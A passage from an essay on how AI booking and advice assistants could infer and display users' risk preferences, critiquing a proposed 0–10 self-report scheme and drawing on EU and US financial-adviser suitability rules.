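The details are less convincing. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the cut-offs and arrival times as illustrations, with no data showing that someone who answers 7 wants to arrive two hours early. Answers of 4 and 6 lead to the same agent, but changing the answer from 6 to 7 shifts the arrival time by an hour. A user equally likely to say 5, 6 or 7 on any given day would have a one-in-three chance of getting the bolder agent. Arrival time is also a poor measure of risk, since two hours may be plenty at a quiet airport and too little at a crowded one. A label based on the chance of missing the flight would mean the same thing at both.

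The risk classes are also a menu, and the default class in the middle covers three of the eleven possible answers. Someone who tends to choose the midpoint of any scale will end up in that class whatever her attitude to risk. The feedback problem can then return in step 5, when the agent starts to learn from her choices. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest asking her after a few bookings whether the layover was too long, too short or just right. This would help because she could say that she prefers a longer or shorter layover than any she has been offered.

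The general question is also not a reliable guide to choices between lotteries, as the section on validity showed. Clatterbuck and colleagues report no trial of the scheme, so its advantage over learning alone is only a prediction. A trial could randomly assign users to agents that use the five classes, an estimate learned from choices, or both. How closely each agent matches its user's attitude shouldn't be the only measure of success, because some people may be more satisfied with an agent whose attitude differs from their own, as Clatterbuck and colleagues acknowledge. Cancelled bookings and later regrets would be better measures.

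### What financial advisers have to do

Human advisers have faced this problem for much longer, and regulators don't let them simply follow the client's preferences. The EU's securities regulator, ESMA, published *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023), which explains how firms that advise clients or manage their portfolios should decide what is suitable under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services. The guidelines also cover automated advice. The firm is responsible for deciding what is suitable and shouldn't give clients the impression that they decide. It can't avoid this responsibility with a disclaimer.

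ESMA tells firms to avoid self-assessments of risk tolerance. A firm should ask how large a loss a client would accept over a given period, rather than whether she feels comfortable with risk. It could also ask what she would choose in an uncertain situation, or how she would react if her portfolio fell by a specific amount. The 0–10 question would therefore be a poor basis for investment advice in the EU. ESMA prefers hypothetical choices to general self-reports, whereas Clatterbuck and colleagues trust the self-reports more. This may be partly because ESMA wants answers specific enough for a firm to act on, and an answer of "7 out of 10" doesn't show how much money a client can stand to lose.

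Firms also have to consider whether a client can afford a loss, which is separate from whether she is willing to risk it. Suppose she has $50,000 and needs $45,000 of it next year for a house. She can afford to lose only 10 percent, however bold she is. Even Schwab's conservative portfolio had a maximum loss of 14 percent, which would leave her with $43,000. A proxy agent that learned only her risk preference could miss that limit.

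In the US, the *Staff Bulletin* from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gives its staff's interpretation of the duties that brokers and investment advisers owe ordinary investors. Advice must be in the client's best interest, judged objectively by her circumstances at the time. Risk tolerance is one item in a profile that also covers her debts, age, tax status, goals and need for ready cash. If essential information is missing, the adviser should generally decline to make a recommendation. *2111. Suitability*, a rule from the brokerage industry's self-regulator, FINRA, lists risk tolerance among similar items, but it does not apply to recommendations covered by the SEC's Regulation Best Interest.

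SEC staff also expect advisers to start with a broad range of reasonable alternatives and then narrow it for the client. Comparing share classes of a single fund is unlikely to be enough. An assistant that showed three nearly identical portfolios would have the same weakness, even if the client was happy to pick one.

On both sides of the Atlantic, the client's attitude to risk is evidence for a judgement that the adviser has to make and defend. This is closer to the tool model, but advisers still have to find out about each client. The EU rules may eventually change, although in November 2026 the European Parliament unexpectedly voted down a package of new protections for small investors. Members objected that it contained too much bureaucracy and too little protection, according to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *EU-Parlament stimmt gegen neue Schutzregeln für Kleinanleger*. None of these rules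 covers flight bookings, so a developer can decide how much of the same care to take there.

### Letting users see and change the estimate

An assistant that has inferred a user's risk preference should show it to her in a form she can check. An α of 0.6 would mean nothing to most people. A sentence such as "I'll book a connection with a 20 percent chance of a miss if it saves you at least an hour and a half on average" describes what the assistant will do, and she can change either number. Similarly, under ESMA's rules, a firm that uses a client's past transactions to fill in a questionnaire about her knowledge and experience must let her review and correct the answers.

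Showing the estimate can also influence her, as displayed predictions did in the television experiments. The assistant should ask for her view before showing the estimate, and record an edit as stronger evidence than silence. Clatterbuck and colleagues recommend publishing track records for agents with different attitudes to risk, including the share of flights missed and the average time spent in airports. With those figures beside the setting, she could see how a change would probably affect how often she misses flights and how long she spends in airports.

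Contradictions are a good reason to ask the user again. ESMA expects firms to look for them and contact the client, for example when she has a cautious profile but ambitious goals. Firms should tell her whenever new information changes her profile, and guard against encouraging her to change it just to make a product look suitable. One warning sign is an update in the days before a recommended purchase. A travel assistant that earns more from non-refundable tickets would have a similar incentive to persuade users that they are comfortable with risk.

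Clatterbuck and colleagues also suggest checking with the user after a bad outcome. If she misses the connection, the assistant could remind her that there was a 20 percent chance of this and ask whether she still wants such bookings. They expect her answer to reveal more than a rating of the trip would, because the question separates the decision from the result. But if the assistant asks only after failures, it will hear from users mainly when they are upset and may become too cautious, so it should also ask after some successful connections.

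Higher stakes justify more questions. ESMA advises firms to consider collecting more detailed information before they offer complex or risky products, and says that clients with riskier profiles are likely to need more frequent updates. A rough calculation shows when an assistant might ask. Suppose it thinks there is a 10 percent chance it has misjudged the user, and that acting on the wrong preference would cost her 5 percent of the amount at stake. A question that settled the matter would save her 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5 percent of that amount, on average. If answering takes $2 worth of her time, the question is worth asking for any decision above $400. The assistant could book a $150 flight on what it already knows, but ask before it spends $3,000 on a family holiday, early enough for her to compare the alternatives.
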